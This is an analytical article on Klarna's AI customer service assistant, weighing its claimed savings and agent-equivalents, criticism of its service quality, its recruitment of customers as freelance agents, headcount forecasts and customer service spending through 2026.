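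Klarna listed its shares in New York on September 10, 2025, and presented its first results as a public company on November 18. Siemiatkowski told investors that the AI assistant was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents and had saved Klarna $60 million, according to the trade publication Customer Experience Dive (2025). The article describes this as a rise from 700 at the beginning of the year, but Klarna had already given a figure of about 800 in May. The figure was 850 when Siemiatkowski spoke in February 2026 at a conference on AI at work held by Charter, a workplace publisher.

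The assistant's workload, measured in full-time agents, had therefore grown by about a fifth since the launch and then stayed level over the winter. Klarna's revenue grew faster, by 24% in 2024 alone and by another 26% in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

However, WhiteSight's *Klarna Strategy Playbook 2026* (2026) reports that the assistant handled 80% of all customer service chats, up from the two thirds that Klarna gave in 2025. Both could be right if customers had begun to contact Klarna less often for each purchase. But WhiteSight is a consultancy, so its figure deserves less weight than one from Klarna's results.

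The article does not give the period for the $60 million, but it seems more likely to be a yearly rate than a total since the launch. Klarna had expected to save $40 million in 2024 alone, so a total of $60 million would leave only $20 million for most of 2025, when the assistant was doing more. A yearly rate would still mean a large increase in savings for each full-time agent equivalent, from $57,000 in 2024 to about $70,000.

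### Leggett's criticism

Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted to cost containment" without thinking about the longer-term effect on customers, and called the company "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment." She said customers had complained that the assistant gave generic answers and could not deal with more complicated questions. The article does not give the number of complaints.

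Leggett also said that Klarna had laid off customer service representatives with institutional knowledge. This conflicts with Siemiatkowski's account that nobody lost a job, and no published evidence shows that Klarna dismissed agents because of the assistant. Klarna may still have lost knowledge even without layoffs, because an agent who spends years on its cases and then moves to an airline's account takes that experience along.

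Klarna's figures do not establish how good its customer service was. In November the company repeated its claim that customers rated the assistant on par with human agents, but that comparison depends heavily on which cases each handles. Siemiatkowski also cited a net promoter score of 73, which is high on a scale from −100 to 100. The score is the percentage of customers who would be very likely to recommend a company minus the percentage who would be unlikely to. It covers Klarna as a whole, so customers who like paying in installments can raise it without ever having needed help.

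Leggett expected customers who got poor service to eventually get fed up and leave. There was no sign of this in 2025, when Klarna's active users rose 32% in a year to 114 million. A year later, growth had slowed to 7%, though service is only one of many possible reasons.

She was also suspicious that the "overpivoting" had coincided with Klarna's preparations to sell shares, and she wondered how much of the cost saving was a matter of "having their optics well managed." Klarna did have a motive to look efficient. But its spending on customer service and operations fell between 2022 and 2024, and Siemiatkowski admitted to lower quality four months before the listing, an awkward time to do so. Her suspicion is therefore more plausible about how Klarna advertised its savings than about whether they were real.

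### Customers as part-time agents

In February 2026 Siemiatkowski told *20VC*, a podcast hosted by the venture capitalist Harry Stebbings, that Klarna was recruiting customer service agents from among its own customers, who could "jump on and work" much as people drive for Uber. The year before, he had mentioned keen Klarna users only as a further source of agents, after students and people in rural areas. At the Charter event the same month, he called hiring customers "the most exciting project we have currently" and said that they worked remotely, under contract, for a few hours at a time.

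Stebbings objected that human agents are often poorly prepared to give premium service and that training them is a heavy burden. Siemiatkowski replied, in Mitchell's summary, that this was why recruiting customers worked so well, because they already understood the product and could relate to how other customers felt. He said their satisfaction and net promoter scores were "through the roof."

None of the reports on the two appearances gives those scores, the number of agents or their pay, so the success is hard to judge. A small group of enthusiasts answering Swedish customers could earn excellent ratings that Klarna might not be able to repeat with thousands of agents in 26 countries. The ratings would also depend on whether the new agents received the same kinds of cases as the contractors' agents.

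Klarna was still advertising the job in Sweden in June 2026, more than a year after the scheme began. By then Klarna was asking for 100 hours a month, which is more than half of a full-time job and a steadier commitment than the comparison with Uber suggests.

Klarna still used outsourced agents. Customer Experience Dive described the recruits as an addition to them, and reducing Klarna's dependence on outsourcing as a long-term plan. Nine months after the Bloomberg interview, Siemiatkowski also repeated his admission about cost. Mitchell quotes him as saying, "Internally, we've focused too much on cost." In the longer quotation in Customer Experience Dive, he tells colleagues that this "has happened" and that "we have to rethink this," so he was still describing the correction as something Klarna had to do.

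### A smaller staff

Siemiatkowski told Stebbings that he expected Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, down from about 3,000 at the time. Munis (2026), in *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*, reported that Siemiatkowski foresaw no layoffs and was relying on attrition of about 20% a year. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Siemiatkowski said he was "more in Dario's camp" than in that of technology executives who played down the disruption.

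The forecast is cautious by his own numbers. WhiteSight puts Klarna's 2025 revenue per employee at about $1.24 million, and its revenue that year was about $3.5 billion, so it had roughly 2,800 employees. If a fifth of them left each year and Klarna replaced nobody, its headcount would fall below 2,000 by the end of 2027. Klarna would have to replace more than half of those who leave for the fall to take until 2030. Siemiatkowski had already mentioned the 2,000 target in August 2024, without a deadline.

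His account of how Klarna shrank needs more care. Customer Experience Dive wrote that the company had gone from 7,000 people to 3,000 "by using AI." But Klarna had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022, so more than a third of that fall, including the 2022 layoffs, came before the company could have made much use of ChatGPT. Charter's version, a reduction of roughly 50% through attrition since 2022, is more accurate if the count starts at the end of that year, though it leaves out the service staff who moved to contractors.

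Siemiatkowski said that average employee pay had risen by nearly 50%, which he presented as the remaining employees' share of the gains from working with fewer people. He did not say whether the freelance agents, who are not employees, would share in those gains.

### Customer service spending

Klarna's spending on customer service and operations began to rise again in 2025, after two years of decline, as we would expect if it was putting more money into human service. In November 2025, Klarna (2025) reported $53 million for the third quarter, against $44 million a year before. (Customer Experience Dive gives $50 million and $42 million, possibly because it used figures that leave out some costs.) In August 2026, Klarna (2026) reported $58 million for the second quarter, up from $51 million. Klarna's *Unaudited Interim Condensed Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) cover the whole half-year,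 so the first-quarter figure can be calculated by subtracting the second quarter's.

| Quarter | Customer service and operations | A year earlier | Change | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $53 million | $44 million | +20% | +28% |
| First, 2026 | $54 million | $51 million | +6% | +44% |
| Second, 2026 | $58 million | $51 million | +14% | +27% |

Spending grew more slowly than revenue in all three quarters, continuing an older trend. Fintech Takes quotes Klarna's statement that customer service and operations fell from about 15% of revenue in 2022 to 7% in 2024. By the second quarter of 2026 the share was 5.6%.

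The comparison with revenue is too favorable, however, because revenue in the second quarter of 2026 included a $69 million gain from selling customers' loans to investors. That gain had no equivalent a year earlier and created no work for customer service. Without it, revenue grew by 18%, the same rate as the value of purchases made through Klarna. The number of active customers rose by only 8%, more slowly than customer service spending, so that spending rose from about 46 cents per customer in the quarter to 48.

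The number of transactions may be the best basis for comparison, because a customer might ask about any purchase. Klarna reported about 3.4 million transactions a day in its November 2025 release and 3.8 million in its August 2026 release. On those numbers, it spent just under 17 cents per transaction on customer service and operations in both quarters. Klarna had said in May 2025 that its customer service costs per transaction had fallen 40% since early 2023. That decline seems to have more or less stopped, though the spending figure also covers other operating work.

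Klarna's spending can rise even if AI saves it money. The saving is presumably measured against what Klarna would have paid without the assistant, and that amount grows with the business. If the assistant saved $10 million a quarter in 2024 and $15 million in late 2025 (a quarter of the yearly figures of $40 million and $60 million), then without it Klarna would have spent $54 million in the third quarter of 2024 and $68 million a year later. That is a rise of 26%, in line with revenue, though the close match is partly luck.

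The effect of the customer-agent scheme is impossible to isolate in the cost line. Suppose Klarna had 100 freelancers, each working 100 hours a month at the 400 kronor an hour it advertised in 2025. They would cost about $1.2 million a quarter before bonuses, or 2% of the line. Ordinary growth or exchange-rate changes could easily hide that amount, and any freelancer who replaced an outsourced agent would also save Klarna the outsourcing contractor's fee.

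It is also unclear where Klarna books those fees. Its income statement has a separate line for "processing and servicing," which Klarna counts as a transaction cost. That line grew faster than customer service and operations, from $187 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $233 million in the second quarter of 2026. The statement does not split either line by type of cost. The fees are probably in customer service and operations, because that line fell by $37 million in 2024, when Klarna expected to save $40 million on contractors. If some of the fees are in processing and servicing, the table understates what Klarna spends on people who answer its customers.

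Revenue growth slowed to 12% in the third quarter of 2026. On November 17, Klarna (2026) reported revenue of $1,009 million, 122 million active customers and a net loss of $65 million. Klarna had warned in August that a change in how it accounts for some loans would lower reported revenue starting in the second half of the year, so the business slowed less than the 12% suggests. The highlights of the release do not include customer service costs. If those costs exceeded about $59 million, they grew faster than revenue for the first time in the quarters compared here.

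### The "AI boomerang"

By late 2026 Klarna had become a common example of a company that replaced people with AI and regretted it. On October 29 the Associated Press published Bussewitz's (2026) *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*, which describes the "AI boomerang," in which companies rehire laid-off workers after AI performs worse than expected. Bussewitz wrote that Klarna "began recruiting human customer service representatives again" in 2025 and that Siemiatkowski had acknowledged relying too heavily on a chatbot to cut costs.

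Klarna fits this definition poorly. It had used human agents throughout, the people it recruited were new freelancers, and "gone too far" was Bloomberg's phrase. The article's other named example is Ford, which said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short. Ford is better evidence that a company overestimated AI, although its figure includes promotions, which are not rehires.

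The wider evidence in the article comes from firms with an interest in hiring. Managers in finance, marketing, law and healthcare told Robert Half, a staffing company, that they had cut jobs because of AI and then hired people to do the same or similar work. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which sells employment tests, said that the reversals were "happening in real time." Bussewitz writes that it is hard to know how common they are. Beaumont said companies do not always announce reversals, so a count based on news reports would miss the unannounced ones and include doubtful cases such as Klarna.
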